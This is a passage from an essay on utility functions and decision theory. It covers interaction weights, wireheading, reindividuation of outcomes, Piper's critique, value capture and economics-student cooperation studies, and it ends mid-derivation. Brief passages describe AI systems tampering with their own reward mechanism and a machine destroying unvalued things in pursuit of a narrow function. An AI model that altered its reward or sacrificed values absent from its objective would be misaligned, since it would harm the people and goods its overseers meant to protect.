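The weights *w* give the worth of each value alone, and the constant *c* controls how they interact. If *c* is 0, the function is a sum. Suppose health alone and wealth alone are each worth 0.2 to her, and both together are worth 1. Then *c* is −15, and the last term adds 0.6 when she has both. The pure product is the extreme of this case, in which neither is worth anything alone. If each alone were worth 0.7, *c* would be about 0.82, and the last term would subtract 0.4, because having one makes the other less urgent.

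People use such forms because they can't rank every outcome one by one. Ten values at five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. With a sum, one can take each value separately, as *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* describes, and match each intermediate level to an equally good gamble between the best and worst levels. One then needs only a scaling factor for each value to put all ten on a common scale. This assumes, roughly, that the agent's preferences about one value don't depend on the levels of the others. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* calls this a strong condition that people don't always satisfy. For example, someone may want more kittens if she has time to look after them and fewer if she hasn't. Neither the sum nor the more flexible form can represent her preferences, so she needs a function that treats kittens and free time together.

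### Does utility need a unit?

Kruel thought that utility would be arbitrary without a physical unit, and that with one it would destroy every value except the one the unit measured. The first problem doesn't arise for the shopper, as it didn't for the traveller choosing a holiday, because we measure her utility with gambles, and her answer of 1/2 or 1/65 is a probability, which has no unit. If we set the utility of a $300 budget at 0 and that of a $1,200 budget at 1, a $600 budget has a utility of 1/2 for someone with the logarithm and 1/65 for someone with the product.

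The second half is wrong too, because we can measure utility in kittens without making the shopper care only about kittens. Suppose she has 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and 20 units of mathematics, and this is as good to her as 30 units of pleasure, 400 kittens and 5 units of mathematics. We could rate every bundle by how many kittens, together with 30 units of pleasure and 5 of mathematics, would be just as good to her. Her own bundle then rates 400 kittens, although 200 of those represent her extra 15 units of mathematics. She'd be foolish to swap her mathematics for actual kittens, because that would lower the rating.

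The other values are lost because the function leaves them out. An agent who measured utility by pleasant sensations alone, as Kruel imagined, might end up "wireheading", or stimulating her own brain to feel pleasure instead of doing the things that used to come with it. Kruel rejected wireheading but asked what basis he had for rejecting it. He has one if he prefers proving a theorem and feeling proud to feeling equally proud with an electrode in his head. These are different outcomes, so his utility function can give them different numbers. A function of the feeling alone must give them the same number, so whoever wrote it has already decided that proving the theorem doesn't matter.

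Kruel pointed out that people do value feelings that come from nothing real, since they watch films and daydream. A commenter replied that a film might be the best part of his day, but he wouldn't want to watch films all day. He would value real experiences more as he had fewer of them and more invented ones. His utility function therefore needs both kinds of experience as inputs, and the two must interact.

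Wireheading also worries people who design artificial intelligence. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, attributes the problem to systems that maximise their total reward by any means, even by altering their own reward mechanism. He doesn't think a system has to work that way to maximise expected utility.

Lives saved are a harder case for Kruel's critics, because some people do think that each further life matters as much as the last. One of the critics said his own utility function was linear in lives, or that he would like it to be. Suppose the shopper adds lives to her logarithms, so that her utility is

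*L* + 3 ln *p* + 2 ln *k* + ln *m*

and suppose that saving a life costs $5,000. A dollar spent on lives always adds 1/5,000 to her utility. A dollar spent on pleasure adds more than that until she is spending $15,000 on it, and the limits for kittens and mathematics are $10,000 and $5,000. If she has $100,000, she spends $30,000 on herself and saves 14 lives. If she has a million dollars, she still spends $30,000 on herself, and she saves 194. Her other values survive, but Kruel is right that one value takes all the rest of the money. She may think that is as it should be.

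With the same function, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can determine her choice. If a stranger asks for $5 and promises to save 10¹⁵ lives, and she thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he can, she expects to save a thousand lives by paying. Her usual charity would save a thousandth of a life with the $5. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and Kruel asked why anyone would worry about it if utility maximisers needn't concentrate on a single value. The problem arises for agents whose utility has no upper limit. If nothing could be better for her than saving a million lives, the stranger's offer is worth at most a millionth of a life, and she keeps her $5. But then saving a second million lives would be worth nothing to her, which the critic with the linear function would not accept.

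### Values the agent has never considered

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to an agent who already ranks every gamble over some set of outcomes. Kruel's worry is partly right, because the theorem doesn't determine how she should value an outcome outside that set. If Kruel's hunter discovers opera, he can use a gamble to place it on his old scale, as the traveller did with Bangkok. This works even if opera is better than anything he knew. Let his best old outcome have a utility of 1 and his worst 0. If he is indifferent between the old best for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of opera and a 0.2 chance of the old worst, the utility of opera is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

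The hunter's old numbers stay the same whatever he says about opera, so the consistency of his old preferences doesn't help him evaluate it. He has to judge it by hearing it or by asking people whose tastes he shares.

He can plan for his ignorance, though. Suppose he thinks an evening at the opera is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8 to him, and an evening by the fire is worth 0.6. If he had only one evening left, he would choose the fire. If he has eleven and can add up their utilities, he should try the opera once. On average, the trial evening is worth 0.1 less than an evening by the fire, but there is an even chance that it will make each of the other ten evenings better by 0.2, an average gain of 1. He still needs a reason for choosing 0.2 and 0.8.

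One of Kruel's commenters warned that an omission is more dangerous in a function that a powerful machine maximises. *p*³*k*²*m* has no term for opera, so the machine would pull down an opera house if selling the bricks would pay for one kitten. A hunter who has never heard of opera might be moved by it before he does any damage.

### When every choice fits some function

Kruel's critics replied that a utility function only records what an agent values. But if we may describe outcomes in as much detail as we like, we can find a utility function that fits any agent, including one that doesn't seem to value anything. Shah shows this by supposing we know what an agent would do after every possible history of the world. At each step, we set its utility to 1 if it does that thing and 0 if it does anything else. The agent then gets 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could get more. This construction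 works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a random list.

Shah's construction involves no probabilities, and without them the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, which we can always supply by placing whatever the agent chose at the top. He still considers the theorem useful to someone who already has probabilities and a ranking and wants to know how to act on them. The theorem is also more restrictive if outcomes are states of the world at a single moment instead of whole histories, but people care about histories. They can care whether someone kept a promise even if the world ends up in the same state either way.

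The critics' reply is therefore correct but weaker than it sounds. Some function would fit even a shopper who chose by rolling dice, so finding one that fits this shopper is no evidence that it records her values. The logarithm is informative because it takes only three amounts as inputs and we can write it down before she goes shopping. It implies that she will buy 202 kittens when the price falls to 99 cents, and if she buys 600, we know it was wrong. We can't use Shah's function to predict her next purchase, because we need to know that purchase to construct the function.

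### Which differences between outcomes count

John Broome raised the same problem for transitivity with the example of a traveller called Maurice, which Mamou (2018) describes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. No utility function over these three options can represent his circular preferences.

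Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone up a mountain. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome carries no such shame. He therefore has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them in an ordinary line:

1. home, when he could have gone to Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when he could have gone mountaineering

We can give the four outcomes utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which removes the circle of preferences. Philosophers call this move reindividuation and, as Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, use it to protect even the most basic requirements of rationality from counterexamples. Any circle of preferences disappears if we split one of the outcomes according to what else was available, so Broome worried that nobody could ever violate transitivity.

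Broome therefore proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice has four outcomes and is consistent if the fear of looking cowardly is a good reason to care, but otherwise he has three and is irrational. Broome's alternative keeps all four descriptions but requires Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home unless something justifies a preference.

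Both proposals require someone to judge which preferences are justified. This troubles followers of David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On a moderate version of Hume's view, an agent may want anything, so long as her preferences are consistent with each other and don't depend on false beliefs. Broome argued that this position can't be sustained, because its defenders must either reject his restrictions, in which case consistency rules nothing out, or accept them and so admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

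Mamou thinks the moderate position still holds. In his view, decision theory assumes that a description of the options contains everything that matters to the agent. Whether a given description does so is a separate question that needs its own theory. This seems right, but anyone writing down a real person's values has to answer that question first.

James Dreier's answer was to ask Maurice. If he cares about how staying at home compares with the mountain he turned down, his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, they aren't. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having been offered Rome, than go mountaineering, a comparison he can make only in imagination. Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more,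 but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home in every case, and so fail Dreier's test, although her choices make sense. To represent her preferences, we need to split Rome into two options. She ranks "Rome when she could have gone mountaineering" first, then mountaineering, then home, then "Rome when she could have stayed at home".

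Mauricette's case is a stronger objection to asking a single fixed question than to asking questions at all. One could let her describe what she cares about and distinguish outcomes accordingly. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, come close to this when they compare three rules for distinguishing outcomes. One is Broome's, another distinguishes outcomes if the agent actually has a preference between them, and the last distinguishes them if they differ in some property she wants or wants to avoid. They favour the rule based on actual preferences, mainly because, as Dreier points out, an observer may think of a reason that would make someone's choices rational but wasn't the reason she had.

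They also find an ambiguity in Broome's rule that is relevant to the charge of smuggling in values. "Rational" may mean only that a preference fits with the agent's other aims, or it may mean that the aims themselves are good. Their example comes from Amartya Sen. A guest offered three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one. Offered only the two smaller pieces, she takes the smallest. She seems to have changed her mind about those two pieces, but she is politely leaving the largest piece each time. On the narrow meaning, it is enough that she cares about politeness. On the wider meaning, we must also ask whether politeness was appropriate on that occasion, and perhaps what justifies the custom. Only the wider meaning requires the theorist to judge her values.

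The narrow meaning still leaves the practical problem of finding out what the agent cares about. Asking her works for cake but less well for complicated gambles, where she may not follow, let alone accept, the theorist's description of her options. Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription usually saves a principle by leaving it nothing to apply to. Once "the smallest piece of two" and "the smallest piece of three" are different options, the two plates have no option in common, so a rule requiring consistent choices across them can't be broken. They want the redescribed principle to *imply* the guest's choices.

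One theory they discuss, by Bossert and Suzumura, offers a partial solution. It represents politeness as a rule that forbids certain options on each plate, and the guest chooses among the rest. Baccelli and Mongin say that the consistency principle, even when adapted to this theory, still places no constraint on choices in the cake example. The rule itself can be tested, however. If the guest never takes the largest piece and otherwise wants as much cake as she can get, she will take the second largest from a plate of four.

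Schwarz suggests a similar discipline for decision theory in general. He would rather put limits on the utility function than change the simple expected-utility rule. Other theorists use a "utility" function that covers only material goods, and revise the rule to deal with regret and similar concerns. Schwarz regrets that both projects are called decision theory, but allows that the second may be more convenient for some purposes. Schwarz's approach has an advantage for someone recording an agent's values, because regret, politeness, or fairness between two people appears in the utility function, where the agent can check whether she cares about it that much.

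Without such a check, an agent can make any choices look consistent by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose a man pays a dollar to swap his apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a banana, and a third to get his apple back. He could claim that he wanted an apple at three o'clock more than he had wanted one at noon. If that is true, he got what he paid for. If he doesn't care what time it is, he has lost three dollars, and the claim keeps him from noticing. We can test Maurice's explanation in a similar way. He says he goes up the mountain because he would otherwise look like a coward, so we can ask what he would do if nobody would ever learn that he had been invited. If he would still go, we were wrong to distinguish his outcomes by whether he looks like a coward.

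## When maximising utility becomes a goal in its own right

Suppose Ruth has written down a utility function that includes everything she cares about, with the right weights. She may want the things it ranks highly, such as her patients' recovery and her children's happiness. Or she may want utility to be as high as possible, whatever the function is. Philosophers call the first kind of desire *de re*, about the thing itself, and the second *de dicto*, about whatever fits a description. A man who wants to marry the richest woman in town may love Anna, who happens to be the richest, or he may want to marry whoever is richest. If Anna lost her money, he would still want to marry her in the first case but not in the second.

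### A case where the two motives conflict

Both motives usually lead Ruth to the same choices, because she has only one utility function. They can conflict when her choice affects which function she will have later. Suppose a private clinic offers her a job. Every doctor who has gone there stopped caring about patients within a year and came to care only about golf, which the clinic provides without limit. Ruth has a 0.7 chance of curing her patients if she stays at her hospital, and nobody will treat them if she leaves.

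| | Stay at the hospital | Take the job |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility by the function she has now | 0.7 | 0 |
| Expected utility by the function she would have after each choice | 0.7 | 1 |

If Ruth wants her patients to recover, she uses the first row and stays. She would use the second row and take up golf if she wanted her utility to be high, whatever it measured. A machine designed to value a high score on its future utility function, whatever that function is, would also use the second row. Ruth might also care about being contented, and count that in favour of the job. Her contentment would then be one item in her present utility function, and she would weigh it against her patients' recovery.

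The second row depends on an assumption that expected utility theory doesn't justify. Since a utility function has no fixed scale, we can halve all the numbers in the golfer's function without changing any of her preferences. The job then scores 0.5 and the hospital scores higher. An agent who wants "utility" maximised across different functions therefore has to choose how to compare them, and the preferences behind the functions don't determine that choice.

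Suppose Ruth instead adds "choosing the option with the highest expected utility" to the list of things she values. Schwarz allowed that a person might value this. Without this extra value, her daughter's concert is worth 10 to her and an evening on call is worth 8. She then adds a bonus of 5 to whichever option has the highest expected utility. If the concert gets the bonus, it is worth 15 and the evening on call 8, so the concert has the highest expected utility. But if the evening on call gets the bonus, it is worth 13 and the concert 10, so the evening on call has the highest. Because both results are consistent, her utility function no longer determines what she should do. With a bonus smaller than 2, the concert comes out highest either way, so the bonus doesn't change her choice.

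Someone who gave 5 points to *not* maximising would be in a worse position, because neither option could consistently have the highest expected utility. If the concert had the highest, the evening on call would get the bonus and beat it by 13 to 10. If the evening on call had the highest, the concert would get the bonus and beat it by 15 to 8.

### Piper on ends about ends

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (2013) argues that maximising utility can't be the supreme aim of every rational agent. She objects to treating the principle that a rational agent maximises utility whenever they act as an account of all rational action. She allows that the theory may apply in areas such as investment and insurance.

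Piper calls an ordinary goal an "object-end" and a goal about how to pursue other goals a "meta-end". Gladys's object-end is to get an education, and her meta-ends are to get it efficiently and with her integrity intact. A person needn't have an end consciously in mind. Piper counts her as having it if discovering that an action would hinder it would move her, other things being equal, not to take that action.

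Efficiency is then one meta-end among many, and an agent may put another above it. Piper's example is Reginald, a mole in a local bureaucracy whose task is to obstruct its work. He floods the office with useless forms, so he has to persuade his superiors that the forms are useful. Rehearsing his arguments would make him more persuasive, but it would bore him, so he relies on his wits. Piper sees nothing irrational in this. An efficiency expert might insist that, by relying on his wits, Reginald has efficiently achieved the aim of relying on his wits. Piper replies that this confuses a result of an action with a new description of it. In the expert's sense every action is efficient, so calling one efficient gives no information about it.

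Piper uses "utility-maximisation" to mean more than efficiency. In her example, Myrtle wants to live simply, perhaps by weaving her own cloth, but she also likes to get things done efficiently. To decide how much efficiency to give up for simplicity, she has to arrange all her ends so that pursuing one doesn't obstruct the others. Piper calls this arrangement a "coherence set". Maximising utility in this sense is a meta-end that regulates all of Myrtle's other ends, including efficiency.

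Piper uses the example of Sylvester to ask whether anyone can fail to maximise utility in this sense. Sylvester has to rank his aims of being a dentist, being a poet and making lots of money. He decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier overall than being a poet. But he then finds himself writing poems, going to readings and publishing a little magazine while he neglects his practice. This troubles him, and he regrets the cavities he won't fill and the cruises he'll miss.

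Piper concludes that Sylvester is failing to maximise his utility, and that this may be rational. In her view, someone can find an end he has ranked low so compelling that he chooses to pursue it and accepts the unhappiness. Inferring from Sylvester's actions that his priorities must have changed would make whatever he did count as maximising his utility, so the principle would rule out nothing. Publishing a magazine is also plainly an action, so the case can't be dismissed by saying that he isn't really acting.

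Her dilemma is that utility-maximisation is either an end adopted arbitrarily or not an end at all. If it is an end that applies to every rational agent, all of Myrtle's other ends must give way to it, and nothing further can justify it. Telling Myrtle to arrange her ends to maximise utility because doing so maximises utility would be circular, but the model recognises no other kind of reason. She would therefore have adopted her highest end arbitrarily.

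Piper also argues that treating utility-maximisation as an absolute end is inconsistent. If Myrtle ranks it above her other ends, she judges that it requires her to sacrifice less than the alternatives do, which implies that it could have required more and been ranked lower. But an absolute end can't be ranked below any other. It would therefore have to be both comparable with her other ends and beyond comparison with them. The inconsistency disappears if Myrtle values maximising utility as one aim among others, which she can rank or reject.

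### A reply for the decision theorist

The decision theorist can agree that maximising expected utility isn't an end. On the summary reading of a utility function, it is a pattern in how an agent pursues the ends she has. It therefore doesn't have to be ranked among those ends, just as a teacher who lines up her pupils by height doesn't have to find a place in the line for the order itself.

Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion, and has Achilles write down, as a third premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two. The tortoise then demands a fourth premise, that the conclusion follows from those three, and so on for ever. People who reason well follow the rule of inference without adding it to their premises. Ruth can likewise choose what best serves her patients and children without adding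 "maximise utility" to the things she wants. Piper herself allows that the principle could serve as a criterion for judging from outside whether an action is rational.

The charge of inconsistency then no longer applies, because it depended on utility-maximisation having a rank among the agent's ends. A justification is still needed, but the agent's other ends can give her reasons to be consistent. The man who paid three dollars to get his own apple back has a reason to make his preferences consistent if he would rather have kept the money.

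Sylvester's case needs a separate answer. He ranked the two lives by how happy they would make him, but he cares about more than happiness. If he would rather be an unhappy poet than a happy dentist, a function that records his preferences gives the poet's life the higher number, and he was wrong to open the dental practice.

Piper expects this answer and says it makes the principle empty again. That would be true if Sylvester's behaviour were our only evidence of what he prefers, but we could also ask him whether he would take a pill that removed his urge to write and left him content with dentistry. If he would take it, that is evidence that he prefers dentistry and isn't acting on his preference. If he would refuse it even on a calm day, he probably prefers poetry. A commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly says that one can fit a utility function to any behaviour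 only by using a trivial notion of resources and outcomes.

If Sylvester would take the pill, Piper and the decision theorist really do disagree. Piper thinks it may still be rational for him to write, because poetry matters to him in a way that his ranking doesn't measure. The decision theorist thinks he is failing to do what he prefers. It is hard to see how poetry could matter to him that much and yet have so little effect on which life he would choose. Perhaps he has no settled preference, in which case no utility function fits him yet.

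Piper also objects that the maximising ideal leaves no room for actions that people value in themselves. She describes a woman who doesn't return insults because restraint is the natural and acceptable way for her to act, whatever the consequences. This is a good objection to a theory that counts only later effects, but the woman's utility function can give a higher number to the outcome in which she keeps her temper, just as Ruth's can take account of whether she told a lie.

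The reply doesn't help someone who thinks of utility as a mental state. Piper distinguishes an end that always comes with happiness from an end that someone pursues only because it leads to happiness. A deep friendship may always bring happiness, but a person who works at it only for that reason is using it as a means. She says that on the classical view, every particular end becomes a means in this way. If Ruth thinks of utility as a feeling of satisfaction and cares for her children to get more of it, she has changed what she wants, even if her children never notice.

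### Standards and decision procedures in ethics

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about whether people should aim at what their theories count as good. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory "indirectly self-defeating" if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who believes that the rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible. Her strongest desire is for her books to be good, and it sometimes drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. But if she cared much less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. Her theory therefore implies that she should keep this desire, even though it sometimes makes her do what is worse for her. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, because a theory about what to aim at needn't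 recommend always thinking about the aim.

Peter Railton makes a related distinction in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). What he calls objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism is the view that a person should decide what to do by trying to work out which act would do the most good. One can accept the first as a standard of right action without accepting the second as a way of deciding.

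Railton describes a husband, John, who says he cares for his wife because he is especially well placed to know what she needs. She might reasonably feel hurt by this explanation. Another husband, Juan, helps his wife because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan may even pay for an extra trip to see his wife when the money would do more good if he gave it to charity. The trip is wrong by his own standard, but by the same standard it is better for him to be the kind of husband who would make it.

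In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith objects to caring about rightness as such. When a good person becomes convinced she has been voting for the wrong party, she usually becomes motivated to vote for the other one. Smith argues that philosophers who separate moral judgement from motivation have to explain this change by a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He calls such a motive a fetish and thinks good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families and friends. His opponents can answer that someone who doesn't know what is right has good reason to want to find out and do it.

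Railton's distinction also applies to expected utility. Suppose Ruth can treat an emergency patient at once by habit, with a 0.9 chance of choosing the right drug. The patient has a 0.8 chance of surviving with the right drug and 0.3 with the wrong one. If Ruth stops to calculate, her chance of choosing correctly rises to 0.97, but the delay lowers the survival chances to 0.7 and 0.2.

| | Expected chance of survival |
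|---|---|
| Treat by habit | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
| Calculate first | 0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.685 |

By the standard of expected utility, she should treat the patient without calculating expected utilities. The same standard applies to her motives. If thinking about her children in terms of utility would make her a colder mother, and she cares about being a warm one, she has a reason, by her own utility function, not to think that way.

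The theories Parfit and Railton discuss give the agent an aim, such as her self-interest or the general good, that can compete with what she loves. John's standard, for example, is the general good, in which his wife is one person among billions. Expected utility theory takes its aims from the agent's own values, so Ruth's utility function already includes her love for her children, at whatever weight she gives it. Maximising expected utility can't require her to love them less for the sake of some other good unless she values that good more.

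The defence of wanting to do right as such does not apply to wanting high utility either. Someone who suspects that her upbringing gave her bad values can aim to do right and hope to correct them. Aiming at high utility, whatever the function, does not protect her from bad values, because a bad function assigns as much utility to its top-ranked outcomes as a good function assigns to its own. Ruth may sensibly want to find out what she values most, but once she knows, a further desire for utility would only give her a reason to play golf.

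### Value capture

People may not keep to the distinction between a standard and a way of deciding. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear, always available count of their steps but nothing like it for the opera.

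Nguyen defines value capture as a process in which an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters an explicit version of some value in her surroundings, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. The explicit version is usually simplified or numerical. Groups can be captured too. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their positions, though the ranking carried no concrete reward.

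Using a simple measure isn't enough for capture. Someone who wants to feel better in her body may aim for a number of steps each day, then ask after a few months whether she does feel better, and drop the target if she doesn't. She still judges the target by her richer idea of health. The roles are reversed for Railton's Juan, who acts from everyday motives but keeps an abstract standard in the background that could correct them.

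Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about whether they wanted to be, say, researchers or activists. Afterwards, most applicants in the online discussions the sociologists studied seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Espeland and Sauder concluded that most of these applicants cared about the rankings directly. Some, though, were only responding to employers, who also read the rankings, so their values may not have changed. Online discussions also can't show what the same applicants would have wanted without a ranking.

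One form of capture is especially relevant to a person who writes down a utility function. In what Nguyen calls "application capture", she describes her values as she did before but applies them according to a measure. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of his articles by how often others cite it. He would still rank truth against fame as he did when he was a student. To detect the change, we would have to ask him about particular cases, such as whether he would rather have written a shallow article with many citations or a deep one with few.

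Nguyen doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. People buy Fitbits because they want the motivation, and the devices seem to work. But he argues that captured people stop adjusting their values to their own lives. When he began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them delicately, and came home happy. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he was also so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left his profession, until he stopped writing to its metrics and followed his curiosity.

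A utility function that Ruth writes herself doesn't strictly meet Nguyen's definition, because it doesn't come from outside, but it can have the same effect if she stops revising it. Suppose she gives weight to her patients' average length of stay because shorter stays have usually meant faster recoveries. If she later sends frail patients home early to improve the average, she is maximising her written function at the expense of her values. She can reduce the risk by noting what each number stands for and checking from time to time whether it still does.

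### Economics students and cooperation

Researchers have tested whether economics students change after learning models in which people pursue their own interests. Kruel's cooperator, who learns game theory and defects, would be an extreme case of such a change. But economics courses teach more than the expected-utility formula, and the formula doesn't require self-interest, so a change in the students' values would not show that the formula caused it.

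*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) describes an earlier experiment in which Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money to divide between a private account and a public one. The researchers multiplied the money in the public account and shared it equally among the group. First-year graduate students in economics put an average of 20% into the public account, compared with 49% for the other participants. But the other participants were school pupils and undergraduates, and probably included more women, who tend to cooperate more in such experiments.

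Frank and colleagues also wrote to 1,245 American professors about their charitable giving and received 576 usable replies. Of the economists, 9.3% gave nothing, compared with 1.1% to 4.2% in the other groups of disciplines. But the economists were about average on other measures, including hours of volunteering.

Frank and colleagues' main experiment was a prisoner's dilemma with real money. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $3 and left the cooperator with nothing. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then went to separate rooms to choose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. In some groups they could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises.

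| | Economics majors who defected | Other students who defected |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 games | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| No promises allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% |

Men defected more often than women, and economics had more men. After allowing for sex, year of study and the rules about talking, Frank and colleagues still estimated that being an economics major raised the probability of defecting by about 0.17. When students could make promises, economics majors and the others defected at nearly equal rates, which suggests that the economics majors cared about keeping their word almost as much as the others did.

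The economics majors might have defected because they expected their partners to. Frank and colleagues therefore asked students what they would do if they knew their partner's choice. If their partner was sure to cooperate, 18 of 31 economics students (58%) said they would still defect, compared with 34% of 41 other students. Different expectations can't explain this gap, although the students were only reporting what they would do.

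If they were sure their partner would defect, 30 of the 31 economics students and 36 of the 41 others said they would defect too. A student who counted each of her partner's dollars as worth *k* of her own would cooperate with a cooperator if 2 + 2*k* > 3, and with a defector if 3*k* > 1 + *k*. Both conditions come to *k* > 1/2, so her choice wouldn't depend on her partner's. But more than half of the non-economists said their choice would depend on their partner's. Many students seem to care about returning good treatment, so a utility function for them has to account for how the partner behaved as well as how much money each person gets.

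These results don't show that economics courses caused the difference. To look for an effect of teaching, Frank and colleagues compared younger and older students in the games without promises. Among non-economists, 53.7% of first- and second-year students defected, compared with 40.2% of those in later years. Among economics majors, the figures were 73.7% and 70.0%. Students in other subjects seem to become more cooperative as they get older, while economics majors hardly do. But the younger and older students were different people, and less cooperative students may have been more likely to stay in economics.

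Frank and colleagues also followed students through one term. In September and again in December, they asked whether a shop owner would tell a supplier who had forgotten to bill him for a computer, and whether a stranger would return a lost envelope containing $100. They also asked what the students themselves would do. Answers shifted most towards dishonesty in an introductory economics class whose lecturer stressed the prisoner's dilemma, less in a second economics class that covered less of this material, and least in an astronomy class.

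Yezer et al. (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, reply that students may be learning the truth about other people. If strangers return fewer envelopes than the students thought in September, a lower estimate in December is more accurate. The students' probabilities would have changed, but not their utilities. Their behaviour could change too, since someone who cooperates only with cooperators will defect more often if she expects more defectors. The students' answers about their own honesty are harder to explain this way. *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) suggests that economics students may instead become more willing to admit to selfishness without behaving any differently.

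### Teaching or self-selection

To separate the effect of economics courses from differences in who takes them, researchers need to observe the same students before and after the courses. Ifcher and Zarghamee explain that a gap between economics students and others at the start of their studies is evidence of selection, and that if the gap widens, this is evidence of an effect of training. They cite Bauman and Rose's (2011) study of charitable donations, which found selection among economics majors but no effect of training. Training did seem to reduce giving among non-majors who took economics courses, perhaps because the majors' giving had less room to fall.

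Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* describes a study of more than 28,000 students in Switzerland, who could give money to help students in need. Over the whole study, 62% of economics students gave at least once, compared with 69% of other students. At least part of this difference existed before any teaching, since 71% of new economics students gave before their first lectures, compared with 75% of other new students.

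Frey and Meier (2003) used records that followed individual students over time to control for fixed differences between them. They found that students of business economics, but not of political economy, were more selfish than average, and attributed this to self-selection. Giving fell somewhat as economics students went through their degrees, but it fell further among medical and veterinary students.

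In a later study, *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) followed students in four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content. They compared them with students on a nutrition course (Girardi, 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). The researchers subtracted the change among nutrition students over the term from the change among economics students, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if generosity fell by 5 points among economics students and by 3 among nutrition students, they would attribute a fall of 2 points to economics.

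*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), a blog post about the study, reports that Girardi and colleagues measured self-interest with a dictator game, in which one player divides some money with another, who has no say. They measured reciprocity with a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. They found that, whatever the course taught, it had no discernible effect on the students' self-interest or on how selfish the students thought other people were.

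This is better evidence about teaching than the 1993 comparison of younger and older students, but it covers only one term, and most of these students had presumably studied some economics already. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019) list ways economics might make people more selfish in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the work. Students might imitate the self-interested agent in the models, or use economics as an excuse for what they already wanted to do. Either could take longer than a term. Miragaya Casillas, Aguayo Estremera and Ruiz Villaverde consider the debate still open because the results vary so much (*Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?*).

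Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, did find that students became less prosocial relative to comparable students outside their programme. They also used difference-in-differences, but they followed more than 900 students from three successive cohorts of a bachelor's programme in business and economics. These students didn't necessarily become more selfish, since the same result would appear if they stayed as they were and the other students became more generous. The effect was stronger among younger students and varied between majors within the programme. The result may differ from Girardi and colleagues' because the study covered a longer period, or because of what business students learn from each other and from courses outside economics.

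## Keeping a plan when the valuation moves with time

A student who becomes less generous over a three-year degree may not notice the change. People's wants can also change within a day, in ways they could easily have predicted. The man who decided on Tuesday to leave his whisky alone might have guessed that he would want it more on Wednesday, with the bottle in front of him. An agent with a fixed utility function doesn't have this problem, and the proof shows what must go wrong for a plan to fail as his did.

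### The consistency result

Ruth's plan for her patient's test result contained only one later choice, but the same argument covers plans with any number of them. Let *u* be her utility function over complete histories, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. Let *s* be the plan with the highest expected utility at the start, and let E be some later point that she has a positive probability P(E) of reaching if she follows *s*. The plan's expected utility is a weighted sum:

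EU(*s*) = P(E) · EU(*s* | E) + (1 − P(E)) · EU(*s* | not E)

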